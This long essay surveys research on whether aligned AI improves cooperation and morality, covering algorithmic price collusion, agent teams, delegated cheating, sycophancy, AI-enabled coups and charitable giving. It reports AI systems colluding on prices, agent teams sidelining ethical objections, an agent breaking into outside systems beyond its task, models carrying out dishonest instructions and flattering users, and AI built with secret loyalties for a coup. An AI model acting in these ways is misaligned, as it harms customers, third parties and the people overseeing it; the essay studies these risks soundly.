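The best-studied example involves prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each algorithm kept a table of how well each price had worked after each combination of the previous round's prices. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the ones that had earned the most. The algorithms had no instructions to collude, no way to communicate, and no initial information about the market.

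They measured the result as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if they act like a single monopolist. In the main experiments, with two firms, Δ ranged from 70% to 90% depending on how the algorithms learnt. Three or four firms also kept prices well above the competitive level.

The algorithms learnt very slowly. In one typical setting they needed 850,000 rounds on average, about 97 years if firms change prices once an hour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also notes that there is little evidence that real firms use this learning method much. But firms could train algorithms in a simulation first. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion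 in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues tested language models as pricing agents. The models also arrived at high prices without instructions to collude.

There is some evidence from real markets. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), in local German petrol markets with two competing firms, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had simply helped each firm understand its customers better, we would expect a single adopter to gain too.

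Researchers disagree about what keeps the prices up. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut its own price too, and then both prices rose again. They concluded that the algorithms had learnt to punish cheating, as cartel members do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. But in 960 of them the rival also cut its price after a forced price *increase*, which a cartel would have little reason to punish. An algorithm that chose its best possible response to its partner would also have gained 17.5% on average. The algorithms therefore failed to deviate because they hadn't found the better strategy, not because the threat of punishment deterred them.

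They then paired each algorithm with a stranger from a different run and stopped both from learning further. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. This result makes it risky to extrapolate to much more capable AI. Such a system might find the profitable deviation and start a price war, which would be good for customers, or it might devise a threat that actually deters its rival from deviating.

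Whatever the mechanism, aligning the software with the firms doesn't remove the problem, because the owners want profit and the software gets it for them. The pricing may also be legal. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that high prices are generally lawful in the United States when sellers reach them without communicating. In one American case, poster sellers on Amazon had first agreed on prices and then written code to carry out the agreement. When algorithms drift into high prices, there is no such agreement for a court to find or a regulator to forbid, though customers lose as much as they would from the cement cartel.

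### Teams that are less ethical than their members

Groups of AI agents with moral training might behave better than pricing algorithms, which have none. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, mainly using models from Anthropic, which trains them to follow a published constitution of ethical principles. The researchers gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to teams built from the same model.

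In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a business consultancy. The researchers based these on cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. In one, the consultancy advised a regional bank on how to expand and raise its profits. The lender Countrywide Financial had tried to do this through discriminatory lending, and settled for $335 million. The other two tasks involved a software team. In one, the team built a system that recommends news, where false stories attracted more views. In the other, it built a system that chooses which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

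Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused unethical requests more often, but that accounted for only about a fifth of the gap on the automated ethics score.

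The transcripts suggest why. A manager agent split the task into small pieces, and the agents working on financial projections or web searches saw only their own piece and didn't consider who might get hurt. Some agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored those agents and then left them off later messages. In one software run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had designed a more balanced system itself, but approved the proposal without comment.

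A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, nearly eliminated the gap in two of the three settings:

| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models, one of which scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. Training individual agents better can therefore help a team a lot, but developers can't assume it will.

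Großmann cites this experiment and others to argue that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned parts don't necessarily make an aligned whole. In one of the others, De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent a default opinion and found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. Conformity also appeared in the Hugging Face attack, where one agent recognised that breaking into outside systems went beyond its task, and then wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

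Großmann concedes that none of these studies establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. One could reasonably say that a model that neglects ethics when it sees only part of a task was never fully aligned, and that teamwork merely exposed the flaw. For intent alignment, though, the general claim doesn't depend on these experiments, because in the prisoner's dilemma two perfectly loyal agents produce a result that neither principal wants.

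It is less clear that agents would make cooperation worse if they all cared equally about everyone. Their common goal would remove the conflict between them and leave the easier task of keeping each other informed. Two such agents could still send both of a town's ambulances to the same accident because neither knew what the other was doing. But they would have no reason to hide their plans or compete for patients, so a shared radio channel would solve most of the problem.

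### Changing the rules, and changing the agents

Restaurants wouldn't tolerate phantom bookings for long. They could charge £10 for every unused table, and an agent would then keep a spare booking only if the extra choice was worth more than £10 to its user. Many restaurants already take card details for this reason. Like the court's fine in the prisoner's dilemma, the fee works even if the agents give no weight to other diners' interests.

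Trivedi and colleagues agree that institutions are the remedy and want developers to design them along with the AI. They also want tests in which the other participants adapt to the system being tested. They worry about waiting for institutions to respond mainly because a company can update a model in days, while new laws and customs may take years. For example, a restaurant can introduce a fee in an afternoon, but a competition authority may need a new law before it can act against high prices.

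Another solution is to have one well-aligned system make all the bookings. It would have no rivals, so it would have no reason to hold spare tables. However, it would repeat any error across the whole city, and whoever ran it could quietly favour some restaurants. Trivedi and colleagues add that even a single system has to deal with people and institutions that respond to it.

Developers could also train agents to cooperate with each other. This would help with restaurant bookings, but pricing algorithms already cooperate too much. An agent that learns to be considerate towards other agents may learn to compete less hard against its owner's rivals. Training for cooperation therefore has to take account of people outside the deal, which requires somebody to decide whose losses count.

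### Asking a machine to cheat

AI can also change how people behave. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people roll a die in private ten times and paid them one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time earns 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it:

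| Who reported the rolls, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following the participant's rule for each number | about 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

When people could choose whether to delegate, about half did, and the results among them were almost identical. The likely explanation is that most people dislike seeing themselves as liars. Writing the rule "if I roll a one, report a six" makes them spell out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit lets them leave that part to the machine.

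In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent or an AI. They asked for dishonesty about a quarter of the time, with no clear difference between human and AI agents. Three of the four language models carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report the true numbers, even though they earned more by obeying. A dishonest boss who replaces an employee with an AI therefore removes a person who might have refused to cheat.

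Training these machines to refuse would help, but more intent alignment wouldn't, since they already did what their principals wanted. Köbis and colleagues found that warnings reduced the cheating. The most effective warning was a specific ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's own instructions, while general reminders about fairness worked less well. A ban for each kind of cheating is hardly practical, because nobody can list them all in advance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave better, although the warnings worked best on the oldest model in the experiment.

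The dial poses another problem. Profit is a legitimate goal, so the machine has to recognize that the only way to increase it here is to lie. It could then ask the user, "Do you want me to report false numbers?" The question might restore much of the discomfort that the dial removed, and the user would still be free to run an honest business for profit.

### Taking advantage of helpful machines

People may also treat a cooperative AI worse than a cooperative person. In *Algorithm Exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they were less willing to cooperate with it and exploited it more.

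The pattern isn't universal. *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies Across Countries*, a 2025 follow-up by Karpus and colleagues, found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, while Japanese participants treated the two alike. Exploiting machines therefore seems to be at least partly cultural, so it could become less common or spread.

Better alignment wouldn't remove this effect and might strengthen it. The more reliably a self-driving car gives way, the safer it is for other drivers to cut in front of it. Those drivers may feel they are only taking advantage of a machine, but they make its passenger late.

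An AI that sometimes retaliates when exploited would do better. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, exploiting a cooperator gives 5, and mutual defection gives each player 1. If an AI cooperates with a person until that person exploits it, then never does so again, and there is always a probability *p* of another round, a person who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − *p*) in total. A person who exploits the AI expects 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. An AI that forgives everything gives selfish people no such incentive, however often they meet it. In traffic, though, drivers rarely meet the same car twice, so the cars would need to share records of how drivers behaved.

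These games don't show whether people who get used to exploiting machines start to treat each other worse. If that doesn't happen, the damage is limited to whoever the machines represent.

### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

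The participants also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use that AI again, so training an AI on such ratings will make it flatter people more. If "aligned" means giving people what their choices suggest they want, better alignment makes this effect worse. But many people would be unhappy to learn that their AI had talked them out of an apology, so a system aligned with their informed preferences would be more honest. This looks like the easiest of the effects on people's conduct described here for better alignment to fix, provided that companies are willing to sell an AI that customers initially like less.

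The experiments measured people's intentions shortly after a conversation, and someone who feels vindicated at that point may still apologise later. But millions of people now take their quarrels to an AI, and the other person in the quarrel may well have a flattering AI too.

### Rulers who need fewer helpers

In all these examples people still need each other, even if they treat each other less well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could let a few people stop needing the rest. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, and attempts to seize power have often failed because enough of them did.

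Suppose a coup needs the help of ten commanders, and each independently has an 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Now suppose ten copies of one AI system replace the commanders, and the system has an 80% chance of obeying. Since the copies all behave alike, the chance that all ten obey is also 80%. Each copy is no more likely to obey than a commander was, but there are no longer ten separate chances for someone to refuse.

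Alignment makes this easier, because it would be risky for the plotter to rely on an army that might pursue its own goals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how someone inside an AI company, not just a head of state, might plot this way by building secret loyalties into a system, so that it appeared to serve the army or a ministry while serving that person. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

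The best reply is that developers could train AI systems never to help anyone seize power illegally. Every copy would then refuse, making the ten copies more dependable than ten commanders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such rules, along with auditing systems for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to powerful AI. Training a system to refuse goes beyond intent alignment, because the system must sometimes disobey its principal.

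Unlawful orders may be hard to recognise. A leader who wants to stay in office might postpone an election on security grounds, replace some judges and move a few police units, and each step might look lawful. If a different agent handles each step, they may miss the larger plan, much as the agents in the consultancy teams missed the ethics of the whole proposal. A plotter with enough control could also retrain the system.

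An AI can refuse to help with a coup and still let people shut it down or retrain it, so refusing orders doesn't have to make it harder to correct when it goes wrong, as some people worry it will. The remaining danger is that the person who orders the coup also controls the retraining, so no single person should have that control. Whether a country divides it depends on the country's politics, and the division probably has to be settled before the systems are in place.

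### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. Companies, governments and culture serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, companies, governments and culture may respond less to what people want.

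Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on ordinary workers. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI does most of the work and taxes on workers fall to 5% of revenue, the government can wait until the strikers give up. A company could likewise wait out a boycott by people who no longer have much money to spend. People can often make others cooperate only because they can withdraw their own cooperation.

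This could happen without anyone being malicious, even if every AI system faithfully serves its own company or ministry. A company that keeps its human staff will lose business to cheaper rivals, and a government that protects jobs may fall behind other countries. Changes in one area also affect the others. AI companies that earn most of the money can pay for most of the lobbying, while AI-made news and entertainment may persuade people that the change is natural.

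People would still have their votes, and institutions that lose one source of support may find another. A government could tax the owners of AI, give every citizen a share in AI companies, or write economic rights into the constitution. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Its example suggests that countries should make such arrangements while their governments still need workers. Großmann agrees that people and institutions will shape the effects of AI, but points out that institutions themselves respond to new incentives. Members of parliament who depend on AI companies for money may not want to tax them.

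### Does competition favour cooperation?

A common fear is that competition among very many AI systems would eliminate everything that doesn't help them win, including kindness. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge replied that kindness itself came from competition. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Competition also needn't produce a single winner. A great many kinds of plankton coexist, even though they compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean. Millidge thinks societies of AI systems might develop cooperative values for similar reasons.

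He names several conditions for this, including roughly equal power, gains from working together, and a memory of who has behaved well. It can still work if one system is stronger than any other, because the rest can unite against it, but not if one is stronger than all the others combined. Millidge also recognises that an AI might be able to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it. People can't do this reliably, which is one reason they follow general rules such as "don't steal".

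Trivedi and colleagues think AI already breaks some of the conditions. AI systems often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and a company can retrain a system or hide it behind a new name. In the repeated game above, this lowers the probability that an exploited agent will recognise the culprit next time. If that probability falls below one half, a selfish player does better by exploiting. Permanent identities and public records could raise it again, so this objection is mainly a reason to build them.

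A more serious problem is that competition favours cooperation with useful partners. AI systems could work well together while neglecting people who had nothing to offer them, just as humans cooperated to build factory farms while neglecting the animals in them. If the systems are intent-aligned, they will look after their principals, whether or not they do any useful work. Everyone else would depend on the principals' goodwill, or on laws that require the principals to share.

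## Would people made richer by AI become more altruistic?

If ordinary people come to depend on the goodwill of those who own AI systems, it will matter a lot how generous these very rich owners are. Some people expect wealth to make the owners generous, because helping others is easy for anyone who already has everything they want. Matthew Barnett disagrees, and his argument is the clearest case against expecting aligned AI to make people kinder.

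### Barnett's argument and Dai's reply

Barnett argues that aligning AI with people would mainly make them much richer, since an obedient AI does things its owner would otherwise pay for. We can therefore predict how people would use it from how they spend money now. In 2019, gifts and charity made up 3.1% of American household spending, and most of the rest went on the household itself, family and friends. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but Barnett doesn't think this has made them selfless.

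Barnett doesn't think selfish spending is bad in itself, because if everyone is rich, a world in which people buy things for themselves may be no worse than one in which they buy things for each other. He worries more about animals and digital minds, which can't buy anything. Most people eat meat even though many privately dislike the suffering involved, and he thinks they might treat AI systems the same way. If the capacity to suffer made AI systems more productive, their owners would have to choose between profit and kindness. Companies could build benevolent AI instead, but employers generally want workers who work for them, not for all sentient life. Barnett concludes that solving alignment could do more harm than good, though he adds that unaligned AI might have worse preferences than people do.

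Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the long-term future, replies that Barnett isn't looking far enough ahead. Dai suspects that selfish wants would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was vastly richer, whereas some moral aims, such as improving lives, can absorb any amount of resources. Economic competition favours people good at accumulating wealth, but it may leave them free to decide what to do with it afterwards. Barnett answers that it's very unclear whether selfish wants can ever be satisfied, and that people don't obviously give away a larger fraction of their income than their ancestors did.

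A small calculation shows how much turns on this. Suppose a woman gets √*x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars a year on herself, and 0.001 units from each dollar she gives away. An extra dollar spent on herself is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.001 when *x* is 250,000. She therefore keeps the first $250,000 and gives away the rest, as Dai would predict. Now suppose she also wants to own more land than her neighbour, and gets 0.002 units from every dollar she spends on this, however much she already has. She will never give anything away, because land always satisfies her more. Finally, she might give 3% of her income out of habit, whatever she earns. The share she gives away in each case is:

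| Yearly income | All selfish wants fade | One selfish want never fades | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| $1 million | 75% | 0% | 3% |
| $100 million | 99.75% | 0% | 3% |

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives examples of selfish wants that might never fade. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. Dai's argument therefore shows that very rich people would spend most of their money on the wants that never fade, which may or may not be moral.

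### What people give now

Barnett's figure has fallen since 2019. American households made cash contributions averaging $2,237 in 2025, or 2.7% of their spending, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). The share was 3.6% in 2021 and 3.8% in 2022, according to Meyers, Paulin and Thiel's analysis of the same survey. Adjusted for inflation, average income rose by about 7% between 2021 and 2025, while contributions fell by about 22%. Four years of modest growth can't show how great wealth would affect people, but they don't support the idea that generosity rises automatically with income.

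Even 2.7% overstates how much households give to strangers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey form, *Section 19*, counts child support, alimony, wedding money and cash for students living away from home, along with donations to churches, political parties and homeless people. Child support, for example, is an obligation to one's own family. Help for strangers can also change much more than the total does. In 2024, the total fell by 3.6%, while charitable donations fell by 27.6%.

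The changes that Meyers and colleagues report for each income group make it possible to work out roughly what households gave in 2024:

| Households | Cash contributions | Share of spending | Share of income before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | $770 | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Middle fifth | $1,930 | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Richest fifth | $5,060 | 3.4% | 1.9% |

The richest fifth gave a larger share of their spending than the poorest fifth but a smaller share of their income, because they also saved much more. The poorest fifth spent about twice their income, some of them presumably by drawing on savings, so measuring giving as a share of income probably overstates their generosity. The richest fifth had about 16 times the income of the poorest but gave less than seven times as much. This looks much more like the effect of habit than of selfish wants fading as people get richer.

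Billionaires are a better test, since their ordinary wants must be about as satisfied as anyone's. Forethought estimates that they own around $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. Some may intend to leave their fortunes to charity, which a yearly figure would miss. Still, 6% is far below the 99% we would expect from Dai's argument if their selfish wants had faded.

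By most estimates, charitable donations in the United States have stayed near 2% of the economy for about half a century, while income per person more than doubled. But people also help each other through taxes, and rich countries now spend a much larger share of their income on the poor and the sick than they did a century ago. Part of this spending is insurance for the taxpayers themselves. Part of it may be altruism that people would rather act on together than alone, in which case charity figures leave out much of what people are willing to do for others.

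People could also achieve a lot by giving the same share of their income as they do now. If AI made the average American household 100 times richer and the household still gave 2.7% of its income, it would give about $224,000 a year. Giving on that scale might be plenty to address a problem of limited size, such as today's extreme poverty, even if no one became more altruistic. It would do less about harms that grow as people get richer, as factory farming has.

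### What people do with a windfall

Wealth from AI might feel more like a windfall than a salary, and people are more generous with windfalls. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (Dwyer and colleagues) studied 200 people in seven countries, including Kenya, Indonesia and Canada, who each received $10,000 from a pair of wealthy donors with almost no conditions. On average, they spent over $6,400 on things that benefited other people. The researchers asked half of them to share their decisions on Twitter and the rest to keep them private. Both groups were about equally generous, so a wish to look good in public doesn't seem to explain the result.

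Only about $1,700 of the $6,400 went to charity. The other $4,700 or so included holidays and dinners that participants shared with others, according to Big Think, and gifts such as the $1,500 an Indonesian participant gave to the family of a friend who had died. Spending on family and friends is kind, but it is also what Barnett predicts. Giving 17% to charity is harder for him to explain, since it is about six times the share of ordinary spending that goes to all gifts and contributions. But the participants had just received a stranger's gift, which may have inspired some of them to give, and nobody knows whether they would give as much if the money came every year.

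People may also give a smaller share of larger windfalls. *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* describes an experiment in which people decided how much of a lottery prize to donate before they knew whether they had won. As the prize rose from €5 to €1,000, roughly a month's salary for people their age, they promised more money but a smaller fraction of the prize. Nobody promised all of the €1,000, although giving everything away is the most common choice in experiments with small sums. They still promised about 20% of it. This is only weak evidence against Dai's prediction, because €1,000 doesn't come close to satisfying anyone's selfish wants.

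Whether a sum seems large also depends on what people compare it with. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied a British game show in which two contestants played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for an average of more than $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over sums that would normally matter to them but looked tiny beside the other amounts on the show. If AI makes people much richer, a gift that would be a sacrifice today might seem trivial to them. But they may get used to larger sums, as people seem to have done before.

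### Causes that nobody would fund alone

People's spending could become much more altruistic even if their characters didn't change. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor consider outcomes that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming or less poverty in distant countries. Everyone who wants such an outcome values it no matter who pays for it. Paul Christiano named these outcomes moral public goods, though Milton Friedman seems to have noticed the free-rider problem they create first.

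Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on ending factory farming as much as one cent spent on themselves. Anyone who gives a dollar alone is 99 cents worse off by their own standards, so nobody gives. If all 1,000 give a dollar, the cause receives $1,000, which each of them values as much as $10 spent on themselves. Each is then $9 better off by their own standards, even though they all care 100 times as much about their own spending.

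However, each person would do even better by letting the others pay. If 999 people give and one keeps her dollar, she gets $9.99 worth of progress against factory farming and still has the dollar. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players, and AI agents loyal to each person would decline to contribute.

A contract doesn't reliably solve this problem. If everyone promises to pay on condition that all 1,000 sign, nobody can benefit by refusing, but a single stubborn or careless person could stop the whole project. If the contract needs only 900 signatures, each person can hope that 900 others will sign without them. Forethought calculates that when everyone signs with the same probability and has no reason to change it, each signs about 89.5% of the time and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. In a population of 100 million, it can fail almost every time, even when success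 would be worth $900 to each person and cost each signatory $1.

Superintelligent AI could make such contracts easy to write and impossible to break, but people would still have to agree to sign them. It could also give people a new way to avoid paying. Someone who expected a contract might alter her own mind to stop caring about factory farming, so that nobody would ask her to contribute. If everyone did this, the cause would lose all its supporters.

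Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore think taxation is currently the best method, with voters choosing the causes. Taxes force people to pay for some causes they don't care about, but governments already fund public goods this way for very large populations. Taxation only works if the government can still collect taxes from whoever owns the AI.

It also works better when many people hold wealth and power. A ruler who owned everything in the example above would still get only one cent's worth of satisfaction from each dollar given to the cause, so he would give nothing. Fifty taxpayers acting together would each get 50 cents' worth for every dollar they paid, which still isn't enough. With more than 100, the tax becomes worth paying. Forethought gives a more extreme example with $100 trillion and 10 billion people, who each value a dollar spent on private projects 5 billion times as much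 as a dollar spent on a shared moral good:

| Who controls the money | Everyday needs | Private projects | Shared moral good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

This argument assumes that people respond to what their money achieves. If they did behave this way, it would hardly matter that Barnett is right about their selfishness. But Forethought concedes that most people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their money whatever the price of doing good, and they rarely give more when they learn that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar. Knowing that others will also pay a large tax may not persuade someone who gives by habit to vote for it.

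Spreading wealth could also reduce giving if Dai is right and selfish wants can be satisfied. A single ruler needs only one palace before he turns to good causes, while a million rich people may each want a palace first. Forethought found cases of this kind, but in most of the cases it checked, widely shared wealth combined with coordination did at least as well as one ruler.

People also have to share a good cause. They might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or cooperate only with people like themselves. If a nationalist values spending on the nation 100 times as much as spending on humanity, an agreement with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to him as one with 10 billion people worldwide (100 × 1 billion versus 10 billion). He and his compatriots would then give generously to each other but might give nothing to foreigners.

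### Trading with people who have different morals

People who don't share a cause can sometimes make a deal instead. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade, and *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. Both think the deal makes the world better, and neither had to persuade the other.

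In the distant future, a group with ordinary moral views might care mostly about the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took the other galaxies, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups might also be able to share the same resources. Suppose one group values bliss, the other values wisdom, and each owns one galaxy. If they can design a society that achieves 90% of what each wants and build it in both galaxies, each gets as much value as it would from 1.8 galaxies devoted entirely to its own goals, instead of 1.

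Trade could help with Barnett's example of AI systems that suffer. Suppose their owners earn $100 billion a year from them, and treating them well would reduce this to $98 billion. A minority with $5 billion to spend could pay the owners $3 billion to do it, and both sides would be satisfied. If good treatment cost $20 billion, the minority couldn't afford it. A few altruists can therefore do a lot of good where kindness costs little, provided they have some wealth and the law allows the deal.

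Trade achieves much less between people who each want as much as possible of one particular thing. If two groups want to fill the universe with temples to different gods, no building will please both, and neither gains by swapping one galaxy for another. This matters because very rich people may spend mostly on wants that stay just as strong however much they get. Forethought thinks compromise works worst for these wants, unless people also share a moral cause.

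### Threats

An agreement can also be extortion. If Alice knows that Bob cares about animals, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Bob would be better off if Alice didn't exist, whereas a real trade leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. Altruism makes this worse, because people who care about strangers give an extortionist more victims to threaten. They may also be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose much of their wealth to people with fewer scruples.

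It isn't easy to ban threats while allowing moral trade. A farmer who accepts money to stop keeping hens in cages is trading if he would otherwise have caged them for profit. If he bought the cages only because he hoped somebody would pay him to remove them, he is making a threat. Paying the first kind of farmer may encourage the second. To tell them apart, a court would have to work out what each would have done if nobody had offered money.

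A few carried-out threats could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose 99% of the world's resources produce happiness, 1% produce suffering because somebody refused to give in to a threat, and each unit of resources creates 100 times as much suffering as happiness. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than an empty world. Someone who thinks happiness and suffering take equal resources to create would be much less worried. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth, but thinks preventing them deserves a serious effort even if that requires sacrifices. Intent alignment provides no protection, since an AI that does what its principal wants would carry out the principal's threats too.

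### When AI persuades people to give

AI could also increase giving by asking people to donate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Nearly 2,900 people had a typed conversation with the AI, a canvasser or, as a control, an AI that talked about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to the charity.

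Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised average donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. The researchers had told it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. This large an advantage may not hold in other settings, since canvassers might do better face to face and £1 is very little money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written by language models also raised more than appeals written by people, but the differences were small.

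About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants another £1 and the same choice. They no longer detected any effect of the earlier conversation, whether it had been with the AI or a canvasser. The AI had raised more money, but there is no sign that it made people lastingly more generous.

The original donations were still useful, since Save the Children can spend the money whatever the donor's motives. Whether the donations were altruistic depends partly on what changed the donor's mind. Someone who gives more after learning what a pound can buy is acting on concern she already had, and would probably be glad to have learnt it. Someone who gives because refusing feels awkward may resent the request and avoid the next one. Someone who gives because of a false claim has given up money for others, but might not have if she had known the truth.

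False claims are a particular risk with persuasive AI. In the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on political opinions, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. A dishonest charity could therefore do as well as an honest one. Companies could also use the same systems to sell holidays and cars, and they have much larger advertising budgets than charities.

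## Would aligned AI improve people's moral views or fix them in place?

The larger hope is that aligned AI would improve people's moral views, and not only persuade them to give more to strangers. Many moral disagreements rest partly on facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one expects families to pressure sick relatives, and an AI that knew what had happened in countries where it is legal could bring them closer. AI could also point out inconsistencies, for example to someone who would report a neighbour for keeping a dog in a crate but buys pork from pigs kept in crates. It could argue for positions that few people defend, and could even run simulations in which people think about a question for millions of years.

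The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that human brains are badly suited to philosophy, which would explain why its main questions have stayed open for so long. If he is right, even modest help might achieve a lot. Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People* describes a proposed voice assistant called SocrAI, which would question people about their moral views, as Socrates did, instead of telling them what to think. Nobody has developed it commercially, although the philosopher Francisco Lara, one of its proponents, says companies have contacted him about it.

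### Would better advice lead people to agree?

In *Convergence and Compromise*, written for Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether people with this kind of help would end up sharing the right values. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. It requires most people with power to accept a correct view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it. They must also want what is best *whatever it turns out to be*. If Alice campaigns against poverty and would carry on even if she learnt that something else did more good, her desire to help the poor is admirable, but it is not the motive that convergence requires.

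MacAskill says he has been surprised by how many people expect such convergence. Some think even a world dictator would have a good chance of producing a near-best future. He and Moorhouse disagree. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, they note, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both vote for a new hospital. With much better technology, the first might want to put everyone into a state of unbroken bliss in which they hardly want anything, and the second would see this as a terrible waste.

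People also sometimes come to agree because of pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the US government to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but the government's power did more than any argument to start the change.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Small differences in their values today might become enormous if they reflected for much longer and could also redesign their own minds. Similarly, two people who set off from the same spot in directions five degrees apart are less than a metre from each other after 10 metres, but almost nine miles apart after 100 miles.

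Past moral progress gives only limited reassurance. People approve of the changes that produced their own values, and those changes might have gone differently if another country had industrialised first. Many past improvements also happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do this. Engineers might design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain, even if the servitude is wrong.

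Superintelligent advice would help only people who wanted to follow it. Politicians today usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and people might choose AI advisers the same way. Even someone who sincerely wanted moral advice might reject some of it, as a medieval European would probably have rejected advice to accept homosexuality. And even if you suspect that after centuries of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

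Another hope is that patient altruists will come to own most of the world because they save more. If their wealth grows by 5% a year and everyone else's by 3%, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's will increase about 47-fold in 200 years. However, people may make the most important decisions long before then, and people with bad goals can also be patient.

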